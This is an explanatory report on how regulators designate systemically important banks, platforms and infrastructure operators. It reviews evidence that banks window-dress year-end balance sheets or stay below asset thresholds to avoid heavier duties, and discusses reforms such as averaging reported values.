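# Does Designating Firms as Systemically Important Change Their Safety Behaviour?

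## What designation is and which regimes use it

Designation places a named firm, service or facility in a class with heavier duties, either by official decision or by automatic rule. Governments use it where the failure or misconduct of a few firms would harm many people who never dealt with them. Financial regulators designate banks, the European Commission designates online platforms, and national regulators designate operators of power, water and transport services. Some recent laws single out developers of the most advanced AI models in a similar way.

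Designation grew quickly after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when governments rescued large banks because they feared that a collapse would harm everyone else. The heavier duties that come with designation are expensive. A designated firm can respond by taking fewer risks, but it can also shrink or restructure until the rule no longer applies, or leave its business as it is and change only the figure that regulators look at.

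Designation places extra duties on certain firms, whereas licensing bars anyone from operating without permission and a general rule places the same duty on everyone. A US bank can be subject to all three. It needs a charter before it can take deposits, it files a quarterly report on its condition like every other insured bank, and it takes on extra duties if its assets pass certain levels.

This distinction affects how firms can avoid regulation. A firm that does not want a licence has to stay out of the business, and a firm that ignores a general rule breaks the law, but a firm that does not want to be designated can often avoid it lawfully by staying a little smaller.

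### Three ways of choosing firms

The simplest test for designation is a threshold on a single measure, such as assets or users. A legislature or regulator sets the threshold, and every firm above it is designated. Labonte and Perkins (2021) list the attractions of this approach in *Over the Line*, a review of US bank thresholds for Congress. It is clear whether a bank qualifies, and neither the bank nor its regulator needs to do complicated analysis. Size also tends to go together with other things regulators care about, such as complex trading, but it often does not measure them directly. A bank that only takes deposits and makes loans is in the same class as a bank of equal size that deals heavily in derivatives.

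A weighted score combines several measures, so a bank can qualify by being complex or closely tied to other banks even if it is not among the very largest. This reflects the harm that concerns regulators more closely than size alone does. Labonte and Perkins warn that several complex criteria may also give a bank several ways to restructure itself and qualify for lighter rules. This is a greater risk with banks near a boundary, which can cross it by changing whichever measure is easiest to change. A bank well inside the class would have to change a good deal, because each measure moves the score only by its own weight.

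Under official judgement, officials decide case by case. They can designate a firm that no formula anticipated, and a firm cannot escape designation just by reducing one number. But the process is slow, firms can challenge decisions in court, and officials may choose not to use the power at all. Many regimes combine these methods, usually with a numerical test for most cases and some discretion for borderline ones.

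### The regimes

Global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) are banks whose failure would damage the world financial system. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, names them every November. It consults the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international bank standards and scores large banks on thirteen indicators. The score sorts G-SIBs into buckets, and national authorities then impose the duties, of which the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) gives four:

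- a capital surcharge, meaning extra loss-absorbing equity, which authorities set as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets (its assets, each multiplied by a factor for its riskiness, then added up)
- a further stock of equity and debt that can absorb losses if the bank fails
- planning, across the whole group, for the bank's own orderly failure
- closer supervision of risk management, data and internal controls.

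The latest list came out on 25 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026). It again has 29 banks, and the surcharges for its lowest three buckets are 1%, 1.5% and 2%, according to Yicai's *2026年全球系统重要性银行名单出炉 我国五大银行分组保持不变* (2026). *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* (Walker, 2026) reports that changes of bucket will raise BNP Paribas's surcharge to 2% and lower that of the Japanese group MUFG to 1%. An increase takes effect in the January fourteen months after the list, while a decrease applies at once unless the national authority delays it.

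Congress and regulators set asset thresholds, and a US bank that grows past one takes on new duties without anyone naming it. The thresholds run from $48 million to $700 billion. Under the rules Labonte and Perkins described in 2021, a bank that passed $10 billion came under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for consumer rules and faced a cap on its debit card fees. It also lost its exemption from the Volcker Rule, which restricts trading for a bank's own profit. Much heavier duties start at higher thresholds, including stress tests, liquidity requirements and "living wills" for winding the bank down. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US law passed in response to the financial crisis, started these at $50 billion. A 2018 law removed most of them for banks below $100 billion, let the Federal Reserve decide whether to apply them to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion, and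 kept them automatic above $250 billion.

The United States designates non-bank financial firms, such as insurers, by official judgement. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, can place such a firm under Federal Reserve supervision and safety standards. This requires the votes of two-thirds of the voting members, including the chair. The Council must find that the firm's financial distress, or the nature, size or interconnectedness of its activities, could threaten US financial stability. The statute uses the term "determination", which the Council treats as synonymous with "designation".

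The Council has rarely used this power. It designated a handful of firms in 2013 and 2014. Between December 2019 and July 2024 it neither identified nor selected any, according to CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), a review by the inspectors general of the financial agencies. The Council's designations committee did not meet in that period, although its charter requires it to meet every quarter.

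According to the U.S. Treasury, the Council voted unanimously in March 2026 to seek comment on new guidance. The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2026), would make designation even rarer. The Council would first ask existing regulators to deal with a risky activity wherever it occurs, and would consider a single firm only if that failed. It would weigh costs against benefits before any designation, which the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) connects to a court ruling in a case brought by the insurer MetLife. It would also identify steps that a firm under review, or its regulators, could take to remove the threat, giving the firm a chance to avoid designation before any vote. The guidance was still a proposal when the inspectors general reported in July.

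The EU's Digital Services Act again uses a single number. The European Commission designates an online platform or search engine as "very large" if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. It relies on figures that the platforms publish themselves and must update every six months, which has led to disputes over how to count users. According to the Commission's *DSA* page on these services, a designated platform has four months to comply. It must assess the "systemic risks" of its service, from illegal content to effects on elections and on children, and then reduce them, for instance by changing the system that recommends posts. An independent auditor checks it every year, and it must give the Commission and approved researchers access to data. Smaller services have other duties under the Act, such as clear terms and conditions, but not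 these. If a platform stays below 45 million users for a full year, the Commission withdraws the designation.

Critical infrastructure rules on computer security cover services such as electricity, water and transport. The EU's first directive on network and information systems (NIS) left each country to identify its own essential operators. Britain, then a member, set thresholds for each sector and let the sector's regulator designate an operator below them if its service was essential. By 2020 the British rules covered 610 organisations, against a forecast of 611, according to the *Post-Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* (2020) by DCMS, the government department then responsible for digital policy. These organisations must take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures and report incidents to their regulator. NIS2 replaced the first directive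 in October 2024 and relies much more on size, covering most medium-sized and large organisations in a longer list of sectors. It also makes their managers answerable for security and requires a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours.

In North America, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards apply to facilities and their control systems. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes them, and in the United States a federal energy regulator approves them. Each utility uses fixed criteria to sort its systems into high, medium or low impact. For example, the systems that control a 1,500-megawatt power plant usually rank as at least medium impact. Duties such as access controls, staff training and recovery plans get stricter as the impact level rises.

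### What counts as safer behaviour

"Safety behaviour" here covers three things. The first is the money and staff a firm devotes to safety. The second is what the firm does differently, such as a bank turning down a kind of loan, a utility separating its control room from the internet, or a platform no longer recommending a certain kind of video to children. The third is less harm, meaning fewer or less severe failures, blackouts or injuries to users.

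Spending is the easiest measure to observe but the least informative, since a firm can spend a great deal on lawyers without becoming safer. The public cares about harm, but the worst harms are rare. A country may go twenty years without a large bank failing even if its rules don't work. DCMS faced the same difficulty after only two years of the British security rules. Because improvements take time, it looked for signs that organisations were taking steps and expected the number and impact of incidents to fall later. Most evidence on designation also concerns steps that firms have taken, and its weak point is usually the inference from those steps to reduced harm.

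Bank capital should be considered separately from risk-taking. A G-SIB that holds more equity because of its surcharge is complying with a requirement. The extra equity protects its creditors if the bank loses money, but whether losses become less likely depends on the bank's lending and trading, since a bank could hold more capital and take more risk at the same time.

### Separating designation from everything else

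Comparing firms before and after designation is a misleading way to test whether it works, partly because designated firms are large. Large firms differ from small ones in how they borrow, what they sell and how hard a crisis hits them, so they would have changed differently even without designation.

Other rules changed at the same time as designation. The FSB named the first G-SIBs in November 2011, while banks everywhere were rebuilding capital after the crisis and adapting to new rules that applied to many of them. The buckets followed in 2012, and the requirement for extra loss-absorbing debt began to phase in only in 2019, so it is hard to say which date divides "before" from "after". The US thresholds have a similar problem. Labonte and Perkins describe how the pandemic and the government's response to it made bank assets surge in 2020, so a bank that crossed a threshold that year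 did so during an economic emergency.

Researchers have three common ways of dealing with this, which a hypothetical country can illustrate. Its parliament imposes heavier duties on every bank with more than $100 billion in assets, and the law takes effect during a recession. Over the next few years, the designated banks cut the share of risky loans on their books from 10% to 7%. Smaller banks, which the law does not cover, cut theirs from 8% to 6%.

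A difference-in-differences study compares how the two groups changed over the same period. The large banks improved by three points and the small banks by two, so the law appears to account for at most one point. This estimate assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, and that the law did not affect the small banks. The second assumption may be wrong because, as Labonte and Perkins point out, banks below a threshold may take up the activity that banks above it give up. If the small banks bought some of the large banks' risky loans, the comparison overstates the law's benefit.

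A regression discontinuity study compares firms just above a threshold with firms just below it. A bank with $101 billion in assets should be much like one with $99 billion, except that it has the extra duties. If banks between $100 billion and $105 billion now hold 6% risky loans on average, and banks between $95 billion and $100 billion hold 7.3%, the law would seem to have cut risky lending by 1.3 percentage points for banks of about that size. A bank ten times larger might respond differently. The gap also reflects every other rule that starts at the same threshold, which is a problem at thresholds like the US $10 billion one, where several unrelated duties begin together.

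Bunching studies compare the number of firms just below and just above a threshold with the numbers expected from how many firms there are at other sizes. Suppose a researcher expects 11 banks in the band just below $100 billion and 10 in the band just above, but finds 16 below and 5 above. Five banks seem to have deliberately stayed below the threshold, although a cluster always has other possible causes.

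That count can also undermine the result from the regression discontinuity. Suppose the five banks that stayed below the line were the riskiest, with 8% risky loans each, because the new duties would have cost them the most. The five that crossed hold 6%, and the eleven that were always going to be below hold 7%. The average is then 7.3% below the line and 6% above it, a 1.3-point gap that appears even though no bank changed its loans. A careful study of a threshold therefore checks for bunching before it compares the two sides.

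### Four competing predictions

The case for designation is that its duties make firms safer. With extra equity, shareholders lose more when a bet goes wrong, so they have reason to watch the bets. Supervisors who see more of the firm can object earlier. A credible plan for letting the firm fail makes a rescue less likely, which gives lenders a reason to be careful too. If this is right, designated firms should change their behaviour more than similar undesignated firms do, and the harm they cause should eventually fall by more.

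A less hopeful prediction is that firms will try to avoid meeting the test. Labonte and Perkins give the example of a bank with $9.9 billion in assets that would serve its customers best by growing to $10.1 billion, but stays where it is because of the rules that start at $10 billion. Other firms might sell a division, or engage in window dressing, which means shrinking the measured quantity for the reporting date and restoring it afterwards. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2018) includes incentives for banks to reduce their systemic importance in the framework's main objective. A G-SIB that permanently closes a complex trading business to get a lower surcharge is therefore doing what the rule's designers wanted, but moving the same trades elsewhere for a few days in December does not serve that objective.

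Some economists worry most that the label itself encourages risk. Lenders could infer from a published list of firms too important to fail which ones a government will save. They would then charge those firms less and watch them less closely, and managers could gamble with the cheaply borrowed money. This is moral hazard, taking more risk because someone else is expected to bear the loss. It is mainly a concern in finance, since lenders don't expect the state to rescue a social network. The Dodd-Frank Act is meant to counter it: one of the Oversight Council's statutory purposes is to end the expectation that the government will shield a firm's shareholders and creditors from losses. Reasoning alone cannot settle whether the label's encouragement of risk or the Act's effort to counter it is stronger.

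Finally, paperwork may replace safety work. Designation brings risk assessments, audits, plans and reports, and a firm can do all of these well without changing anything important. It may even move its best safety staff from fixing problems to documenting them. The duties on very large online platforms seem especially prone to this because so many of them require a document. But compliance has economies of scale. Labonte and Perkins contrast a bank with a staff of 20 that must hire one more accountant with a large bank that already has departments of them. The biggest designated firms probably have enough staff to do both the paperwork and the safety work, so if one does crowd out the other, it should show up first among firms that have only just crossed a threshold.

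## Banks that shrink their books on the reporting date

Window dressing is the easiest way for global banks to avoid heavier duties. The Basel Committee calculates most of a bank's G-SIB score from its balance sheet on the last day of its financial year, so each bank knows the date in advance.

### How the score works

The sample consists of the 75 largest banks in the world, the previous year's G-SIBs, and any others that national supervisors add. For each of the thirteen indicators, the Basel Committee divides a bank's amount by the sample total and multiplies by 10,000. A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures scores 300 basis points ("points") on that indicator.

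The indicators fall into five categories, each worth a fifth of the overall score:

| Category | Indicators and weights | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) | Year-end |
| Cross-border activity | Claims on other countries, liabilities to other countries (10% each) | Year-end |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to other financial firms, borrowing from them, securities the bank has issued (6.67% each) | Year-end |
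| Substitutability (how hard the bank would be to replace) | Assets held for clients (6.67%) | Year-end |
| | Payments (6.67%), underwriting (3.33%), trading volume (3.33%) | Whole year |
| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives, assets with no market price to value them by, securities held for trading or sale (6.67% each) | Year-end |

The overall score is the weighted average, rounded to the nearest whole point. A bank that scores 130 or more is a G-SIB. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* page lists the buckets, which are 100 points wide. Scores from 130 to 229 carry a surcharge of 1% of risk-weighted assets, which rises to 1.5% at 230, 2% at 330, 2.5% at 430 and 3.5% at 530. Supervisors can override the result in exceptional cases, but a bank's home supervisor needs a stronger justification to lower the surcharge than to raise it.

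In 2013, two years after publishing the first version of the method, the Committee capped the substitutability category at 500 points, because the category had counted for more than intended at banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody. In 2018 it agreed to add trading volume as an indicator from 2021, halve the weight of underwriting to make room for it, and include banks' insurance subsidiaries in several of the indicators. It has not changed the 130-point line or the buckets since fixing them at the end of 2012.

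None of these reforms changed the reporting date. Ten of the thirteen indicators, which carry about 87% of the weight, are still measured on the last day of the financial year. The other three are totals for the whole year, so reducing activity for a week in December barely affects them.

### A worked example

Over-the-counter derivatives are contracts that two parties negotiate directly instead of trading on an exchange. In a typical one, a bank swaps fixed interest payments for variable ones. The indicator uses the notional amount, the face value on which the parties calculate the payments. Two banks that swap interest on €100 million never exchange that sum, but both report it. This is why the sample's derivatives came to €715.9 trillion at the end of 2024, more than six times its total exposures of €112.3 trillion.

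Suppose a bank has an overall score of 235 and holds 4% of the sample's derivatives, or about €28.6 trillion. That share gives it 400 points on the derivatives indicator, which has a weight of one fifteenth, so derivatives contribute about 27 of the bank's 235 points.

In December the bank lets contracts with a face value of €8.6 trillion expire without replacing them, which cuts its derivatives by 30%. The derivatives' contribution to its score falls by 8 points, and the overall score drops to 227. The cut also shrinks the sample total slightly, which offsets about a fifth of a point of that fall. The bank is now in bucket 1, so its surcharge is 1% instead of 1.5%. If it has €600 billion of risk-weighted assets, it needs €3 billion less equity. In January it writes new contracts and is as large as before.

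The bank can fund €3 billion of its assets with debt instead of equity, so it gains the difference in cost between the two, not €3 billion in cash. If shareholders expect a return of 10% and lenders accept 4%, the bank saves about €180 million a year in exchange for a few days of lost business.

A cut that lowers a bank's score from 280 to 272 does not help it, because both scores are in the same bucket. The cut also does not help if every other bank makes it too, since each bank's share then stays the same. A bank's score rises when its rivals shrink and it does not, so each bank has more reason to shrink if it expects the others to.

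The score is meant to reflect how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely it is to fail. In the example, the bank's failure would do slightly less damage on 31 December and the same damage on almost every other day, but the bank has €3 billion less equity to absorb losses.

### What European banks did at year-end

Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, looked for this pattern among 166 EU banks between the end of 2014 and early 2020. The official score is calculated only once a year, but EU banks send their supervisors detailed balance sheets every quarter. The study used these to estimate each bank's score at the end of March, June and September. If banks shrink for the reporting date, their scores should fall in December and recover by March.

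In the main estimate, G-SIBs' scores fell by nearly 20 points on average in the last quarter of the year. All banks' scores fell by about 5 points, those of banks that report to the Basel Committee by about 4 more, and those of G-SIBs by a further 12. Some G-SIBs cut their scores by more than 70 points. The largest cuts were in derivatives and in lending to and borrowing from other financial firms.

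The 5-point figure for every bank looks too high, since the typical bank outside the G-SIB group has a total score of only about 5. In a direct comparison, G-SIBs' scores fall by an average of 16 points from September to December. The 12-point gap between G-SIBs and other reporting banks is more reliable, and it is large enough to matter for any bank near the edge of a bucket.

Up to 13 banks would have faced heavier requirements if their scores had been measured in the neighbouring quarters instead of at year-end. Ten of them would have been in a higher bucket in at least one year, and three would have joined the G-SIB list. Six G-SIBs fell into a lower bucket at every year-end from 2015 to 2019 and were back in the higher one each March. Chance seems unlikely to explain this pattern.

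The evidence is weaker for the three banks that stayed off the list. Two of them were above the threshold only in the September before a year-end or only in the March after it, and the paper acknowledges that ordinary shrinking or growth could explain this.

Garcia and colleagues estimate the relief for the 13 banks at more than €31 billion of equity a year, or 0.6% of their risk-weighted assets in early 2020. This total counts every bank that benefited in any year, but no more than ten benefited in the same year, so the relief at any one time was probably smaller.

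All these estimates depend on the sample totals, which the Basel Committee publishes only for year-ends. If banks outside Europe also shrink in December, the September totals were higher than assumed, and the European banks' September scores were lower than estimated. In a test that assumed every total drops by 15% in the last quarter, eleven banks still changed bucket. The number fell to five when the December scores were also estimated in the same way as the others, instead of taken from the official figures. An error in the opposite direction is also likely, because banks shrink somewhat at the end of every quarter, so the March and September figures understate their normal size.

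Other researchers have found similar patterns. Garcia and colleagues cite a study of euro area banks by Behn and colleagues (2019), which had about half as many banks in its sample. It found a year-end fall of 3 points at reporting banks and a further 8 points at G-SIBs. Berry and colleagues (2021) found that US G-SIBs mainly cut derivatives at year-end, and that the cuts grew after the G-SIB rules took effect.

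Two further findings by Garcia and colleagues suggest that capital is the motive. First, G-SIBs with less capital to spare shrank more than the others. Second, G-SIBs that could not reduce their capital requirement by lowering their G-SIB score behaved no differently from reporting banks that were not G-SIBs. Some G-SIBs are in this position because EU countries also designate banks that matter within their own country as "other systemically important institutions" (O-SIIs), which carry a surcharge too, and a bank on both lists has to meet only the higher surcharge.

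### Whether the G-SIB rules cause the fall

Comparing G-SIBs with other banks cannot separate the effect of the surcharge from that of the other rules G-SIBs face. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, compared banks by how close their scores were to the next bucket line. A bank that scores 225 has a strong reason to shed a few points in December, while a bank at 180 has none. Being near a line has no obvious connection to a bank's tax position or its customers' habits.

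The researchers had quarterly data from 2010 to mid-2022 on 70 banks, which held about 97% of the world's over-the-counter derivatives. The data start well before 2016, when the surcharges began to phase in, so a difference-in-differences study was possible. Fifteen banks usually scored within 40 points below a threshold, and the other 55 were above a threshold or far from one. The researchers measured how far each bank's derivatives fell at each year-end below their level in the quarters on either side.

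Before 2016 both groups cut their derivatives by about 5% at year-end. Afterwards the 55 banks carried on as before, while the 15 banks just below a line cut more and more, reaching over 20% in 2019. The rules added an estimated 8 percentage points to the year-end fall at banks just below a line, after allowing for size, business model, capital, country and the national surcharge. Among banks with more than €800 billion in assets, the estimate was 11 points.

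The 15 banks held €351 trillion of derivatives in mid-2022, and 8% of that is about €28 trillion. The study's rounded figure is €30 trillion, or about 5% of the world total. Since 2016 the average bank in the study has cut its derivatives by 9% at year-end, or about €56 trillion across all 70 banks. On these figures, the G-SIB rules explain roughly half of the fall. This is a large effect for an indicator that makes up only a fifteenth of the score.

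The paper also tested whether the business had moved to other banks for a few days. If it had, the 55 banks should have started to shrink less at year-end as they took on what the 15 gave up. They did not, so the contracts seem to have disappeared from the market until January.

Banks just above a line shrank much less than banks just below one. Naylor and colleagues suggest that a bank just above a line expects its supervisor to move it back up if it dips below, so it does not bother to shrink. If they are right, supervisors' power to override the score already discourages some window dressing, though it does little to deter banks that are trying to avoid moving up.

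The study covers only fifteen banks, and the gap between the groups was statistically significant in 2017, 2018 and 2019 but not in 2020 or 2021, when it was about 5 points. According to the study, the later figures are probably too low because each bank had to stay in one group for the whole period even though its score moved. The grouping also depends on reported scores, so a bank that shrinks from 235 to 227 every December counts as "just below" partly because it shrank. That probably does not create a false result, since a bank that shrank for some unrelated reason would be as likely to land in the middle of a bucket as just under a line. The €30 trillion figure assumes that the very largest banks in the group behave like the average one.

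The results for repos, which are short-term loans secured on bonds or other securities, are weaker. Banks just below a threshold increased their year-end cuts by 13 points more than the others, but this was only marginally significant. In a separate study described by Naylor and colleagues, Bassi and colleagues (2023) used records of individual repo deals. They found that in the last four days of the year, G-SIBs close to a threshold cut the repos that count towards the score and kept up those that do not. G-SIBs further away cut neither kind. The pattern is telling, but it comes from only six banks.

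### Customers, taxes and the calendar

Banks have other reasons to be small on 31 December, because many taxes, levies and payments into funds for failing banks depend on year-end balance sheets. Kotomin and Winters (2006) argued that banks are largely responding to customers, who prefer to hold cash at year-end and run down their positions to get it. Dealers also cancel offsetting derivatives as part of ordinary risk management, which reduces notional amounts for reasons unrelated to any surcharge.

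The evidence supports part of this explanation. Both groups that Naylor and colleagues compared were already cutting derivatives by about 5% before any surcharge applied. Banks that have no chance of becoming G-SIBs also commonly adjust their balance sheets at year-end. Garcia and colleagues found that the liquidity coverage ratio, which compares the assets a bank could quickly sell with the cash it might lose in a month of stress, rises at year-end by about 15 percentage points at G-SIBs and other reporting banks, and by up to 30 at the rest.

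But taxes, holidays and customers' habits existed before 2016, and they also affect banks that are not just below a bucket line. Another cause could explain the results only if it began at about the same time as the surcharges and affected those 15 banks but not the other 55. Neither study suggests one. The year-end fall in derivatives is probably about half due to seasonal factors and half due to the G-SIB rules.

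Garcia and colleagues point out that a year-end figure misstates a bank's importance whatever made the bank shrink its books. Because the score depends on each bank's share of the total, a bank that keeps its books steady scores higher when its rivals shrink theirs, and it may have to hold more equity. Clients may also find it harder to borrow or hedge in the last days of the year, when several of the largest dealers pull back at once.

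### Using averages instead of one day

In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed to replace year-end figures with averages over the whole year. It preferred averages of daily values but also asked for views on using month-end and quarter-end values. Banks would still report once a year and would send the averages without the underlying daily data.

Brief cuts lower a bank's score less when the score averages more frequent values. Suppose the bank in the example cuts its derivatives by 30% for the last five of the year's 250 working days. Its daily average falls by 0.6%, which takes less than a fifth of a point off its score and leaves it in bucket 2. With quarter-end values, the December cut alone would take off 2 points, and four brief cuts a year would take off the full 8. With month-end values, the bank would need twelve cuts. With daily averages, it could lower its score by 8 points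 only by running a smaller derivatives business all year.

Earlier rule changes suggest that averaging reduces window dressing. Allen and Saunders (1992), cited by Garcia and colleagues, studied US banks in the late 1970s and the 1980s and found that much of the window dressing of capital ratios disappeared when regulators made more use of quarterly averages. The leverage ratio, which compares a bank's equity with its total exposures, also provides evidence. Some countries let banks calculate it from quarter-end positions, while others require daily averages. Aldasoro and colleagues (2022), cited by Naylor and colleagues, found that EU banks, which could use quarter-end positions, withdrew from repo markets at those dates much more than banks elsewhere.

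Daily averaging has drawbacks. Some figures are hard to produce every day, especially the value of assets with no market price. The Committee considered allowing less frequent averages for these, and for smaller banks, but noted that banks might then concentrate their window dressing on the indicators averaged less often. Banks might also do less business if they can no longer shrink just for the reporting date. *Basel war on window-dressing may smooth liquidity, at a price*, an article on the proposal, suggested that the change could calm repo markets at year-end but reduce the amount of business banks can take on. Such a reduction would fit the framework's aim of making G-SIBs less systemically important.

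The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments on window dressing on 16 October, together with a consultation on the rest of the scoring method. The amendments came too late for the November 2026 list, which uses figures from the end of 2025. Some banks may also have to report less. Banks with exposures above €200 billion must currently publish their indicators even if they are outside the main sample. Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, calculated that raising the threshold to €350 billion would cut the number of these additional banks by 60%.

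### The Federal Reserve's reform

US G-SIBs calculate their surcharge by two methods and apply the higher result. Method 1 follows the Basel approach. Method 2, usually the stricter, includes a measure of short-term wholesale funding, which is money a bank borrows for short periods from other financial firms and large investors. It also multiplies a bank's figures by fixed coefficients instead of comparing them with current world totals.

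Because Method 2 uses fixed coefficients, a bank's score rises as the economy grows, even if its share of world banking does not. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the US G-SIBs, argues in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* that this penalises banks for ordinary growth. It calculates that the size score of a bank with a constant global share would have risen by 29% under Method 2 over the years it examined, and not at all under Method 1. Walker (2026) reports in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* that six US banks now face higher surcharges at home than under the Basel method, and that the gap is the widest on record.

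The Federal Reserve proposed changes to the surcharge in March 2026. According to PolicyRisk's *Fed Updates Risk Formulas for Mega-Banks*, banks would have to report annual averages of daily or monthly values for certain indicators now measured on a single year-end date. The proposal, published in the Federal Register, would also update the Method 2 coefficients and then adjust them every year for inflation and real economic growth. It would narrow the Method 2 score bands so that a small change in score has a smaller effect on the surcharge.

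Narrower bands would remove the large reward for crossing one particular line, but they would not by themselves remove the reason to window dress. If the surcharge rose by 0.1% of risk-weighted assets every 20 points, instead of 0.5% every 100, the most that the bank in the example could save by shedding 8 points would fall from €3 billion of equity to €600 million. But the bank would be within 8 points of a line far more often, and its saving, averaged over all the scores it might have, would be €240 million under either system. The incentive would be weaker for the few banks close to a line today and stronger, on average, for the rest. Averaging the reported values over time makes a brief cut unprofitable, though an average of month-end values would still leave banks some room to window dress.

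Better Markets, a non-profit group outside the industry, supports parts of the proposal and opposes others. It told the Federal Reserve that it must correct eight legal and procedural deficiencies before issuing a final rule. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, testified on 1 December 2026 that the Fed expects to finalise the changes shortly, but she gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. Until a new rule takes effect, a bank's figures on 31 December still count towards its US surcharge.

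## Firms that stay below a threshold or shrink back under it

A bank that shrinks at the end of December usually returns to its old size by mid-January. Firms can also respond to a threshold in ways that last much longer, such as holding back growth for a year or more, selling whole businesses, or buying a competitor to move well past the threshold at once. These choices cost more than a year-end adjustment, and they can change how much harm a firm's failure would do.

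### Why a firm would stop short

A bank close to a threshold can grow past it and pay for the extra rules every year, or stay just below it and give up the profit from growing further. In *Watch what they do, not what they say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021) estimated what the rules cost from how many banks avoided the thresholds in the Dodd-Frank Act. A bigger cluster of banks just below a threshold implies more expensive rules above it. This method avoids relying on banks' own figures, which regulators often use and banks have reason to inflate.

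The rules' estimated costs are small. Those that start at $10 billion cost as much as a 0.41% tax on a bank's annual profit, and those that start at $50 billion add another 0.11%. A bank with $10 billion in assets and a 1% return on them makes $100 million a year, so crossing the threshold costs it about $410,000 a year, the profit on $41 million of assets. The banks in the study earned 1.6%, which makes the cost about $660,000. At the same return, a bank with $50 billion in assets pays $4.16 million a year for both sets of rules, roughly the pay of 52 compliance officers.

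At first sight, this cost seems too small to stop a bank from growing. A bank that could reach $10.5 billion in assets but stops at $10 billion gives up $500 million. At a 1% return, that would earn $5 million, about twelve times the cost of crossing the threshold.

The last assets a bank adds earn much less than its average asset. In the model that Alvero and colleagues use, a bank grows by offering savers a better interest rate, which it pays on all its deposits. Each extra dollar therefore adds less profit than the one before, and the bank stops growing when the next dollar would add none. Near that point, it can shrink a little while losing almost no profit.

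The model gives an exact figure for the loss. Let x be the natural logarithm of the bank's preferred size divided by the threshold. A bank that stops at the threshold loses a share of its profit equal to 1 − (1 + x)e^(−x), which for small gaps is about x²/2. Halving the gap therefore cuts the loss by about three quarters. For banks that would earn 1% on assets at their preferred size, the choice at $10 billion looks like this:

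| Preferred size without the rules | Profit lost each year by stopping at $10 billion | Yearly cost of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| $10.5 billion | $0.12 million | $0.43 million |
| $11 billion | $0.47 million | $0.45 million |
| $12 billion | $1.77 million | $0.49 million |

The first bank should stay below the threshold and the third should grow past it. The two options cost the same for a bank that would otherwise choose to hold about $11 billion in assets. At the $50 billion threshold, the break-even point is a bank that would otherwise choose about $52 billion. Banks much larger than that pay to comply with the rules and keep growing.

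The researchers used this logic to estimate the cost of the rules. Banks do not all sit at exactly $9.99 billion, because deposits and asset values fluctuate, so the researchers added a random error to each bank's size. They assumed that without the rules the number of banks would fall smoothly as size increases. They then found the cost that best reproduced the cluster they saw between mid-2010 and mid-2018.

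### Whether the cost is really that small

The rules seem to cause the clusters. Alvero and colleagues found none at these thresholds before the Dodd-Frank Act, and none afterwards at $20 billion or $40 billion, round numbers that trigger no new rules. The clusters also shrank after Congress relaxed the rules in 2018.

The size of the cost is less certain, because the estimate assumes that banks give up almost no profit by staying below the threshold. If the billion dollars that takes a bank from $10 billion to $11 billion earned the same 1% as the rest of its assets, a bank that stopped short would forgo $10 million a year. The same cluster of banks would then imply a cost more than twenty times higher.

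The true cost seems to be higher than 0.41% of profits. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post by Donald Morgan and Bryan Yang on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that the cap on debit card fees, one of the rules that apply at $10 billion, costs banks above the threshold about $10 billion a year in total. For that to be only 0.41% of their profits, they would have to earn $2.4 trillion a year, far more than all US banks earn together. Banks near the threshold may depend less on card fees than the largest banks do, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

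In the model, a bank that stays just below the threshold earns slightly more on each dollar of assets because it pays less for deposits. But *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* (Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, 2021) found that banks trying to stay below $10 billion reported a lower return on assets. Some of them may already have been paying for staff and systems they would need after crossing. But if staying below the threshold itself reduces profits, banks must expect the rules to cost more than the model suggests.

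Banks' own estimates of the cost are usually much larger still, and Alvero and colleagues suspect that banks inflate them to win lighter rules. The true figure probably lies between the two. Even a fairly small cost can explain why banks stay below the threshold, since holding back growth for a while also costs them little.

### Waiting below $10 billion, then jumping

The New York Fed post found clear avoidance at $10 billion, although it is sometimes read as showing that banks do not avoid thresholds. Morgan and Yang counted every bank with between $9 billion and $11 billion in assets once per quarter. The share of these observations below $10 billion rose from 48% in the five or so years before the Dodd-Frank Act to 77% in the five or so years after it. The distribution did not shift in the same way between $7 billion and $9 billion, or between $11 billion and $13 billion.

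They also followed banks just below the $10 billion threshold. Before the Act, about 15% of observations between $9 billion and $10 billion (25 of 167) came from banks that spent the next four quarters above the threshold. After the Act, 7% did (16 of 217). They found no systematic evidence either way at the $50 billion and $250 billion thresholds, where they had only a handful of banks to study.

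*Regulatory Thresholds and the Supply of Small Business Credit* (Dhasmana, 2026) later confirmed the $10 billion result. It found no jump in the number of banks at $10 billion between 2006 and 2009, but a clear excess just below it between 2012 and 2019. Banks that crossed in the later period charged small businesses more for government-backed loans and made those loans smaller and shorter, so borrowers bear some of the cost of crossing.

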